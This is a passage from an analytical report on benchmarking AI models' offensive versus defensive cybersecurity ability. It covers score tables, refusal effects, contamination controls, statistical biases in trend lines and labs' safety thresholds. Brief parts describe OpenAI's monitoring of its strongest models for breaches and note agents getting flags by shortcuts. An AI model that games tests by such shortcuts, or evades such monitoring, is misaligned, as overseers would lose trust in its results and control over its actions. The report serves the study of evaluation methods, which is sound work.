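Kassianik and colleagues also studied how scores depend on spending by rescoring finished runs with a limit of $0.80 per attempt instead of $2.10. They counted any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 to $2.10 | Boss of the SOC, $0.80 to $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
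| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

They conclude that the two kinds of work respond differently to larger budgets. On a hacking puzzle, a larger budget lets an agent explore for longer and recover from false starts. On an investigation, it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the field that mattered. DeepSeek v4 Flash fits this description. In a separate run with a limit of $4.20, it made 4,938 tool calls instead of 4,450, but its defensive score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls.

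GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6). Each of the two stronger models gained least on the test where it already scored over 91% at $0.80, which left little room for improvement. DeepSeek v4 Flash is the only model in the table with plenty of room on both tests, so the conclusion depends heavily on it. But a limit of 250 messages, separate from the budget, may have held it back on defence. It reached that limit in 8 of its 93 defensive attempts at $2.10, and in 14 of 93 at $4.20.

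### Scores without any logs

Some of the defensive scores may reflect memory, so Kassianik and colleagues also had six models answer the questions without logs or tools. They then repeated this with the official answers to earlier questions included, as in the full test.

| Model | Question only | With earlier answers | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
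| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three models earned about half the points without seeing any evidence. Given the earlier answers but still no evidence, Opus 4.8 reached 74.8%. The logs and tools therefore added only 19 points to its score, compared with 69 points for Fable 5. This makes Fable 5's 88.4% better evidence of an ability to investigate than Opus 4.8's 93.9%.

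Opus 4.8 might have found the same answers in the logs even if it had never seen them before. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the control's results are consistent with contamination but don't show how it happened, and they ran the control only once per model. They also report no such control for Cybench, which has been public since 2024. Memory may matter less there, since human reviewers in Milner and colleagues' study attributed only nine of 127 suspicious flags to recall. Still, the comparison is uneven if only one side is corrected for memory.

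### When a refusal counts as a failure

Refusals distort the attack scores far more than the defence scores. Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench entirely because of its 117 refusals, whereas refusals affected only 5 of its 93 attempts on Boss of the SOC.

The published figures also show how the other models did on the attempts they didn't refuse.

| Model | Refused, of 117 | Not refused | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
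| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 78 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 107 | 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 110 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 112 | 89 |

Sol solved every challenge it seriously attempted, so its official score of 9.4% is almost useless as a measure of ability. The last two columns somewhat overstate the models' ability, though. A model might refuse harder challenges more often. Kassianik and colleagues also detect refusals partly by looking for phrases that express apology or inability, so a model that worked hard and then wrote that it couldn't find the flag could count as refusing. That might explain some of GPT-5.5's seven refusals, but it can't explain Sol's 106, because Sol averaged only 1.4 tool calls per attempt.

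OpenAI verified the testers' account around 20 July 2026, and they ran the three GPT-5.6 models again on 23 July.

| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | Boss of the SOC before | Boss of the SOC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Within two weeks, Sol went from scoring 82 points higher on defence than on attack to scoring 8 points higher on attack. Fewer refusals are the obvious explanation for its rise on Cybench, but Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the changes to verification alone, since the date and OpenAI's own systems may also have affected the scores.

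The drop on defence supports their caution. All three models lost 12 to 14 points, and verifying an account seems unlikely to make a model worse at reading logs. Refusals probably didn't cause the drop either, because none of the three had refused a defensive attempt before. The unexplained drop is about as large as the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

### Sec-ACE and its missing attack scores

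Sec-ACE, Cisco's benchmark of four families of security work, covers newer models. According to Yang and Karbasi, it grades hacking challenges and live exploitation by an exact flag or a completed objective, and investigations by an answer key. For repairs, an AI judge compares each patch with the published security advisory. Cisco also reports whether a known exploit still works on the patched code and whether the patch passes hidden tests from the project. Antipov and 商傳媒 report the same leading scores for models tested by 10 November 2026.

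| Family | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Live exploitation | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The repair score comes from the least reliable grader, given that Wei and colleagues found that AI judges often approve a patch because it resembles the official one. Sec-ACE also uses a different harness for repairs, a small coding agent that works directly in the project's code. It runs the other three families through a general agent with a command line and file tools.

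In these results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber did best at attack and Anthropic's models did best at defence. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of 5 November, describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws, so its results are a poor guide to how OpenAI's general models compare with Anthropic's.

A larger problem with the leaderboard is that ten of its 28 models have no attack scores. Yang and Karbasi explain that for eight of them, the providers refused the attack tasks or don't serve them. Those ten models hold seven of the eight best defence scores. If missing attack scores were unrelated to defensive skill, that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

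This is more likely to be because companies put the tightest restrictions on their most capable models, which are also the best at investigation, than because skill at defence comes at the expense of attack. The top attack scores on Sec-ACE therefore come from a pool of at most 18 models that leaves out most of the strongest defenders. According to 商傳媒, some of those 18 also refused part of the live exploitation work, so their scores may be too low.

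Kassianik and colleagues scored refusals as zero, while Sec-ACE leaves a blank for a model with no attack results. A blank is less misleading, but that model's attack and defence results still can't be compared. AISI avoids the problem by testing with safeguards switched off, as it did for its Zero Energy range. Its scores are a better guide than scores from an ordinary account to what a model could do for an attacker who gets round the safeguards, but a worse guide to what a customer will get.

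Price does not predict performance well on Sec-ACE. The average capture-the-flag challenge cost between 6 cents and $3.84, depending on the model. Antipov reports that the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the challenges, more than the three most expensive models.

### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Some of these difficulties disappear if attackers and defenders work on the same flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests both on 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each flaw. Several people who had worked on Cybench helped with BountyBench, which reuses Cybench's agent.

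One flaw was in Lunary, a platform for building AI applications. A logged-in user could delete another organisation's project because the server didn't check who owned it. BountyBench turns each flaw into three tasks:

- In Detect, the agent gets the code and any necessary logins but no hint about the flaw. It must write an attack that works on the current version and fails on a version where somebody has fixed a known flaw. Damage such as a crashed server or deleted data also counts.
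- In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and a specific goal, such as deleting one particular project. Its attack must achieve the goal on the current version and fail on the fixed one.
- In Patch, the agent gets the description and must change the code so that a prepared attack fails while the system's other checks still pass. One successful patch for Lunary added a single condition to a database command.

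Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. They ran two of the underlying models in both a commercial coding harness and their own simpler one.

| Model and harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simple harness | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
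| o3 in the simple harness | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30 points higher on defence than on attack in Claude Code, but 7.5 points higher on attack in the simple harness. The settings also differed, since the simple harness used the model's extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial harnesses help with patching because they have special tools for reading and editing code, which help little with writing attacks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that the framework also mattered in contests that combine attack and defence, where matching the model to the right one changed results by a factor of up to 2.6.

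With o3, Codex refused 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% in the simple harness, where the instructions described the agent as a security expert hunting for rewards. These refusals probably lowered Codex's Exploit score somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points.

BountyBench's Patch scores are probably too high because it replays only one prepared attack against each patch. Shen and colleagues later found that many patches that stop one exploit fail when tested against several. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and say that adding a system and its tasks can take tens of hours of manual work.

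When the results are converted into money, the Patch successes across all eight agents were worth $69,508 and the Detect successes $9,700. These totals are a poor way to compare the tasks because they count the same flaw again for every agent that handles it, include the whole reward for a patch even though the agent already knew what the flaw was, and assign no value to the attack in the Exploit task. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The effect of the harness is the result most likely to carry over to newer models.

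### Contests in which the services must stay up

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 live matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams of AI agents defended identical machines while trying to break into each other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4. Teams lost points when their services went down.

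| Definition of success | Teams, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a flaw and kept all services up | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest definition of success, defenders were well ahead, and the difference was statistically significant. The lead disappeared once the services also had to stay up. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. In the published match results, 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that didn't. For the furniture retailer, a fix that takes the shop offline costs money even if no intruder ever arrives.

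Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the common view that AI favours attackers. It counts against confident versions of that view, but it doesn't establish that the two sides are equal. With so few matches, the difference between the attackers' 28.3% and the full defenders' 15.2% could plausibly be anything from a 30-point lead for attack to a 4-point lead for defence. The 46 results also aren't independent, because both teams in a match defended the same kind of machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did, so even the defenders' early lead is less certain than it looks.

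The setting also limits the result. Humans sometimes had to redirect the agents. Attackers had only 15 minutes, so they rarely completed long attacks. Some defenders may have kept intruders out only because the opposing agent got stuck. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they used and recommend to defenders.

Stronger models have since played a longer version of this contest. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes CyberArena, in which researchers from several institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, ran 466 matches among 12 models. A match has three rounds of 20 minutes, with new flags each round, and a defender's patches carry over between rounds. Capturing the opponent's flags, protecting one's own, and keeping the service working each count for a third of the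 score. A defender that shuts a service down or blocks all its traffic therefore loses points.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.8, and the open model GLM-5.3 came third with 68.5. Sol, which refused most of Cybench on an ordinary account, ran here in OpenAI's Codex. Attack and defence skill correlated at 0.85 across the models, close to the figure for the Chinese models on Kassianik and colleagues' two tests. The link was weaker for particular kinds of flaw. Except in cryptography, a model that was especially good at exploiting one kind wasn't necessarily good at defending against it.

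CyberArena also gives a rough idea of how much an active defender hinders an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the 40 challenges when working alone against an undefended target, with two tries at each. In the third round of matches on the same 30 challenges, they captured 52%, 37% and 35% of the flags. Some of that drop probably comes from having to defend at the same time and under time pressure, rather than from the opponent's patches.

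Speed seems to have separated the best defenders from the rest. In the first round, Sol deployed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the other models took between 3.9 and 12.3. After losing a flag in one round, Sol lost another in the next 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others. In one match, Opus 4.8 found the same flaw as Sol, plus two variants that Sol hadn't found. It waited until it had all three fixes before deploying them at 18.9 minutes, long after Sol had taken the flag. Opus 4.8's work would probably have scored higher on a patching benchmark that didn't take time into account.

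### Why 94% at attack and 81% at defence can't be compared

A percentage score depends on the tasks as well as the model, so GPT-5.5's two scores in the first table don't prove that it is 13 points better at attack. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 hacking puzzles, including all of the 40 easiest, and correctly answers 75 of 100 questions about intrusions. It looks slightly better at attack. If the tester drops the 40 easiest puzzles, the same model's attack score falls to 40 out of 60, or 67%, and it looks better at defence.

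The curve behind the time-horizon studies makes the point precisely, because in it the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Let *A* and *D* be a model's abilities at attack and defence, and let *a* and *d* be the difficulties of the two tests. The scores reflect *A* − *a* and *D* − *d*, and the gap between them is

(*A* − *a*) − (*D* − *d*) = (*A* − *D*) − (*a* − *d*)

The first bracket on the right is what people want to know. The second is the difference in difficulty between the tests, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Different rules for hints, repeated tries and partial credit add further differences.

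Two models that take the same two tests can still be compared with each other. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's cancels *a* and *d*, leaving

(*A*₁ − *D*₁) − (*A*₂ − *D*₂)

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 on Cybench, which tests attack, but lost to it on Boss of the SOC, which tests defence. Unless memorisation or refusals explain the difference, GPT-5.5 is stronger at attack relative to defence than Opus 4.8 is. These results don't show whether either model is better at attack than at defence.

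Security Today reported that Simbian's results show a significant gap between AI's offensive and defensive abilities, although Simbian's benchmark tests only threat hunting, a defensive task. Xu and colleagues are more careful, and warn that the best scores in their survey are for reference within each benchmark, not for ranking across benchmarks.

A contest between attackers and defenders comes closer to measuring both on a common scale, because every flag an attacker captures is one a defender has lost. The balance between them still depends on the rules. In CyberArena, both sides start work on a new flaw at the same moment, whereas a real organization might have months to fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, or might learn of it only when an intruder exploits it.

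## How does uneven coverage distort a trend line?

Uneven coverage can make attack look further ahead of defence than it is, even if every benchmark is accurate. Part of this distortion is arithmetic, another part has been measured by METR on software tasks, and the rest is inference. The attack tests also contain errors, some of which make attack look weaker than it is.

| Cause | Likely effect | Basis |
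|---|---|---|
| No trend line for defence | Readers take missing data for slow progress | Inferred |
| More benchmarks on one side | That side's first crossing comes earlier | Arithmetic, given some assumptions |
| Less frequent testing | The recorded crossing is late | Arithmetic, given some assumptions |
| Tasks that are easy to mark | The line rises faster than ability in general | Inferred, mostly from other fields |
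| A changing mix of tasks | The slope changes, in either direction | Measured on software tasks |
| Saturation, token limits, refusals | Attack looks weaker | Measured on attack tests |
| Undefended targets, shortcuts to the flag | Attack looks stronger | Partly measured |

### The missing line for defence

There are published time horizons for hacking but not for defence. Without a trend line for defence, the published time horizons don't show whether it has stood still, is level with attack or is ahead. A reader who sees only the steep line for attack may conclude that defence has stood still.

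General indexes of AI progress don't fill the gap in security coverage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, and Cybench was the only security test among them.

Out-of-date results can also look like a lag. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the language models tested in academic papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning with the best model available at the time. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's general index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so they often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions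 about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

Their study doesn't cover security, but ALERT-BENCH fits the pattern, because it relied mainly on a model that was already 18 months old. The summary "AI misses 40% of attacks" would describe that model, not the best AI of the day. Academic attack benchmarks go out of date too, but for attack there is also AISI, which tests some models before their release.

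A rough trend line for defensive tasks may not need many new experiments. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from scores others had published on nine benchmarks. This shortcut needs an estimate of how long each task takes a person, and it assumes a typical slope for the success curve where only an overall score is available. On METR's own tasks, it usually came within 25% of the full method. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, notes that few benchmarks report human times. ExCyTIn-Bench already has scores for 19 models, so timing some analysts on its questions and marking the answers pass or fail could be enough for a first attempt.

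The result might still be meaningless if human time doesn't predict which tasks are hard for AI. METR saw this with questions about videos, where video length had little effect on whether a model answered correctly. A question about a long video doesn't necessarily involve more steps than one about a short video. Searching a large log may be similar, since the size of the log could matter less than the number of clues an agent has to connect.

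A new series can also be too steep if it leaves out good early models. Suppose the best model of January 2024 had a horizon of ten minutes, but testers ran only a weaker one with a horizon of five. A year later, the best model reaches 80 minutes. The true horizon doubled three times in twelve months, or once every four months, but the measured horizon doubled four times, or once every three months. METR suspects that missing early models had this effect on one of its maths series. A late start could therefore make progress in defence look too fast, even while the lack of older data makes defence look neglected.

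### Twenty chances to be first

The side with more benchmarks will probably record the first crossing of a threshold, because it has more chances. Suppose AI's attack and defence abilities reach some threshold on the same date on average. Each benchmark shows the crossing somewhat early or late because of its particular tasks, harness and scoring. Assume that these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. If people date the crossing by the first benchmark to show it, the expected date is

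*μ* − *σc*ₙ

where *μ* is the true average date, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *c*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For two draws, *c*ₙ is about 0.56, and for twenty it is about 1.87.

| Benchmarks | First crossing, if *σ* is 6 months | First crossing, if *σ* is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the true date | On the true date |
| 2 | 3.4 months early | 1.7 months early |
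| 7 | 8.1 months early | 4.1 months early |
| 20 | 11.2 months early | 5.6 months early |

With 20 attack benchmarks and two defence benchmarks, attack appears to cross the threshold about eight months before defence, although the true dates are the same. With the seven attack and two defence benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list in their survey, the apparent gap is nearly five months.

The standard deviation matters a great deal, and six months is an assumption. METR (2026) says the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, a factor of two equals 5.7 months of progress, so if the error bars are a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about three months. But that estimate covers only one suite of tasks run by one team. Peters and Lyptus measured horizons that differed by roughly a factor of ten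 after allowing for the trend, or about 19 months of progress. A standard deviation of six months is therefore plausible, and so is anything from three to ten months.

Independent errors are less plausible, because many attack benchmarks use similar puzzles and test the same models. If the errors within each side have a correlation of *ρ*, the false lead is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the eight months to about five and a half.

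If 22 benchmarks are equally likely to show the crossing first and 20 of them test attack, the probability that attack comes first is 20/22, or 91%. With seven attack benchmarks and two defense benchmarks, it is 78%. An observer who saw attack cross first would therefore learn very little from it. These probabilities don't depend on the standard deviation or on the normal distribution.

Comparing average dates instead of earliest ones removes this bias, but the result is still uncertain because an average of two benchmarks is imprecise. If the standard deviation were six months, the difference between the two averages would have a 95% margin of error of about nine months. Real gaps smaller than that would be hard to detect without more defence benchmarks.

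Using the earliest date can be reasonable. If a model passes one hard hacking test through real skill, it has that skill, and an official worried about misuse shouldn't wait for it to pass the other nineteen. The false lead arises only when someone compares the earliest attack date with the earliest defence date.

### Tests that come late

A threshold crossing between two tests goes unnoticed until the second test. If the crossing is equally likely at any point in the interval, the average delay is half the interval, which is six months for yearly tests and half a month for monthly ones. This assumes that testers run each test on schedule, get the result immediately, and never see a false pass or fail. Slow publication would lengthen the delay.

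This delay adds to the head start from having more benchmarks. In the example below, each side runs all its benchmarks on the same day.

| | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of benchmarks | 20 | 2 |
| Testing interval | One month | One year |
| First crossing, compared with the true average date | 11.2 months early | 3.4 months early |
| Average wait for the next test | 0.5 months | 6 months |
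| Recorded date | 10.7 months early | 2.6 months late |

Attack now appears to lead by more than 13 months, although the two abilities reach the threshold at the same time. If defence were really a year ahead, the two would appear nearly tied in the records.

Testers can avoid most of the delay by dating each crossing to the release of the model that achieved it instead of the day of the test. AISI and METR both plot release dates. This works only if somebody tests every important model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity means it may measure some models late or skip them. If a tester skips the first model to cross the threshold, the crossing will be dated to the release of a later one.

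Going back to test old models also helps, as SecRespond did by running successive releases in a single study. But companies withdraw some old models, which is partly why METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models when it introduced a new version of its task suite.

A constant delay moves a trend line to the right without changing its slope. If the delay grows, as it seems to in academic papers, the line is too flat.

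Developers who test for dangerous abilities partly allow for late detection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that because developers can't run evaluations constantly, they set a safety buffer, an alarm level that a model should reach some months before the dangerous one. The buffer has to match the testing schedule. With yearly tests and a six-month buffer, the alarm would come too late half the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a plan that ties some of its testing to signs of a jump in ability, because the jump may already be too large for the planned safeguards when someone notices it. Safety buffers cover dangerous abilities, so a company has no similar reason to look early for progress in alert triage.

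### Easy marking and fast learning

Tasks that are easy to grade automatically are also easier to train on, and offensive security has more of them than defensive security. If AI also learns these tasks fastest, benchmarks will tend to cover the areas where progress is fastest. METR raises this possibility about its own evidence, and adds that benchmark authors may pick fields where they expect progress soon.

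Rates of progress differ between fields. In METR's comparison, the doubling time was about three months for a maths competition, where a program can check the answer, and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Driving differs from maths in many ways besides how easily results can be checked, though. Tasks done by clicking through a website are also a counterexample. A program can check whether an agent has completed them, yet their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. They grew at a similar rate, about two years behind.

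The scoring method also affects results. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Performance drops similarly under the stricter tests of patches.

Easy marking gives attack a lead over defence, and some of that lead may be real. If companies train models heavily on exploits, the models will get better at them, and a steep line for exploits is accurate. It would be a mistake to extend that line to parts of an attack that are harder to mark, such as staying unnoticed for weeks. It would also be a mistake to compare easily marked attack tasks with hard-to-mark defence tasks and attribute the whole difference to one being attack and the other defence.

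Patching offers a fairer comparison because a program can grade it. The best score on SEC-bench nearly tripled in about a year. The benchmark's check is weak, but the rise suggests that scores on defensive tasks can also climb quickly when the tasks are easy to grade.

### A pool whose contents change

Many trend lines combine several sets of tasks, and the mix can change. Suppose a model solves 80% of hacking puzzles and 30% of real exploits. On a pool that is four-fifths puzzles, it scores 70%. If the testers later change the pool to four-fifths exploits, a model with the same abilities scores 40%. Time-horizon methods adjust for the length of tasks, but they can't adjust for a change in the kind of task.

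METR's estimated trend for software tasks changed when it revised its task mix. In January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131, equivalent to an increase in yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5.

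The comparison between METR's two versions is the best direct evidence that the choice of tasks can change a slope, but it isn't perfect. The versions cover slightly different sets of models and use different software to run the tests. Their 95% intervals for the doubling time (129 to 211 days, and 107 to 161) overlap. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models in that calculation.

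A few tasks can also greatly change the estimate for one model. METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and it fell from 12 hours to just over seven. At a doubling time of 131 days, that drop equals about three months of progress. Most other models' time horizons barely changed. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks suited Opus 4.6 particularly well.

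Peters's pooled trend line for hacking covers tasks from terminal commands to capture-the-flag challenges. As a model's time horizon grows from seconds to hours, the skill being tested also changes, so it is hard to say what a doubling of the horizon means.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem in METR's data. They estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time, instead of assuming that it rises evenly with the logarithm of that time, and their model predicted results on held-out tasks better. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

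Nobody has shown that hacking tasks have a flat stretch in the same place. If they do, Peters's best models of mid-2025, with a horizon of six minutes, were in the middle of it, and some of the rapid growth that followed was easier than it looked. A defensive line might be flat somewhere else, so equal growth in the two time horizons wouldn't mean equal growth in ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses results from Cybench and BountyBench to estimate how much AI could help attackers, also cautions that a model able to solve a challenge that takes people 40 minutes won't necessarily solve every shorter one.

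### What studies of benchmark selection have tested

Ho and colleagues came closest to testing these effects. They estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale. When they refitted the scale 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. By their conversion to time horizons, that range corresponds to doubling times of about 3.5 to 5.2 months, depending only on which benchmarks were included.

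That is reassuring about random gaps but not systematic ones. Dropping general benchmarks at random leaves a similar mixture, whereas security benchmarks leave out particular kinds of work, such as containing an intruder. If a collection has no defence tests, no random subset of it can show what those tests would have found.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether AI companies' choice of benchmarks makes progress look faster. They compared benchmarks that at least one major company had reported with those that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result could be due to chance. With only nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate bias.

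Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in their method, although the questions haven't changed. In an index of cyber skills, separate benchmarks that draw on the same kind of puzzle would have much the same effect. Since capture-the-flag and penetration-testing challenges account for at least eight benchmarks and alert triage for one, a scale that weighted each benchmark equally would mostly measure puzzle-solving.

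None of these studies tests the claim that the side with more benchmarks has the earliest crossing. Researchers could test it by taking a collection that covers both sides well, deleting defence benchmarks at random until only two remain, recording which side crosses first, and repeating this many times.

### Errors in the other direction

Saturation hides progress among the strongest models, and it should affect attack first because the attack benchmarks are older. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found signs of saturation in 29, more often in older ones. Keeping the test questions private didn't help much. Their index is

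*S* = e^(−(*g*/*e*)²)

where the *g* in the exponent is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and the *e* beneath it is the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the top five models are indistinguishable.

Five of the highest Cybench scores from Kassianik and colleagues range from 94.1% to 85.5%, giving a saturation index of about 0.77. Five of their highest scores on Boss of the SOC, the defensive test, range from 93.9% to 87.1%, giving an index of about 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues would class both benchmarks as highly saturated, so on this evidence saturation isn't only a problem for offensive benchmarks. However, the index treats small benchmarks as even smaller than they are. Without that adjustment, the figures fall to about 0.20 and 0.43.

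Token limits have a clearer effect. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges and found that each doubling of the computing budget brought roughly the same extra progress, with no plateau. It also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so a fixed limit understates the newest models most and makes the trend line too flat as well as too low. In Lyptus's study, a larger budget moved one model by the equivalent of about ten months, more than the eight-month false lead in the example above.

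Some of the strongest models are missing from the attack results because they refuse the tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Cybench. A trend line based on results from ordinary accounts might therefore show attack ability falling while companies were releasing more capable models.

Undefended targets have the opposite effect. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests of attack need to include active defenders as well as puzzles and passive targets. The drop in captured flags against live opponents in CyberArena is consistent with this.

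Shortcuts inflate attack scores too. Milner and colleagues found that agents reached the exploitation stage in 89% of runs with a genuine capture, but in only 42% of runs where they got the flag by a shortcut. The inflation varies by benchmark, so a pooled series that moved from Cybench, which had the lowest share of genuine captures, to stricter tests would appear to slow down even if models kept improving at the same rate.

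These errors don't cancel out neatly. Token limits cause tests to understate the newest models' abilities the most, but the effect of an active defender on the trend line's slope is unknown. AISI could measure that effect by testing several generations of models on the same cyber range, with and without a defender.

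## Can today's evidence say which threshold AI crosses first?

Today's evidence can show which threshold AI crosses first only for particular pairs of thresholds. AI companies have defined thresholds for attack, and OpenAI has announced that one of its models reached the highest. The main safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set no thresholds for defence, so there is no date for defence to compare with it.

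Crossing a threshold should lead somebody to act. When a model becomes dangerously good at hacking, its developer adds safeguards or delays its release. The equivalent threshold for defence would be the level at which an organisation could safely hand a job to a model, such as dismissing alerts without human review.

### The thresholds that companies have set

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every company in that industry body has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The companies set their thresholds in different ways.

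OpenAI has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model could help with work ranging from complex intrusions to exploits for unknown flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Kovacs (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems by itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

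Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold. A model crosses it if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyber. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework.

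These documents reasonably leave out defence, since they exist to prevent severe harm and a model that is good at alert triage is not a hazard. But Google and OpenAI both rely on AI defence when deciding how to handle dangerous models. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models past its cyber threshold, partly because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense". Google doesn't say how good that defence would have to be.

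In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". It already monitors its strongest models with detectors that check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is alert triage in which the suspected intruder is an AI model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, but the announcement doesn't include the share of real breaches the system misses or its false alarm rate.

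### Ruling out danger and proving reliability

OpenAI's account of Astra changed within a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had Critical cyber capabilities. By 2 September, Kovacs was reporting that Astra had reached the Critical level.

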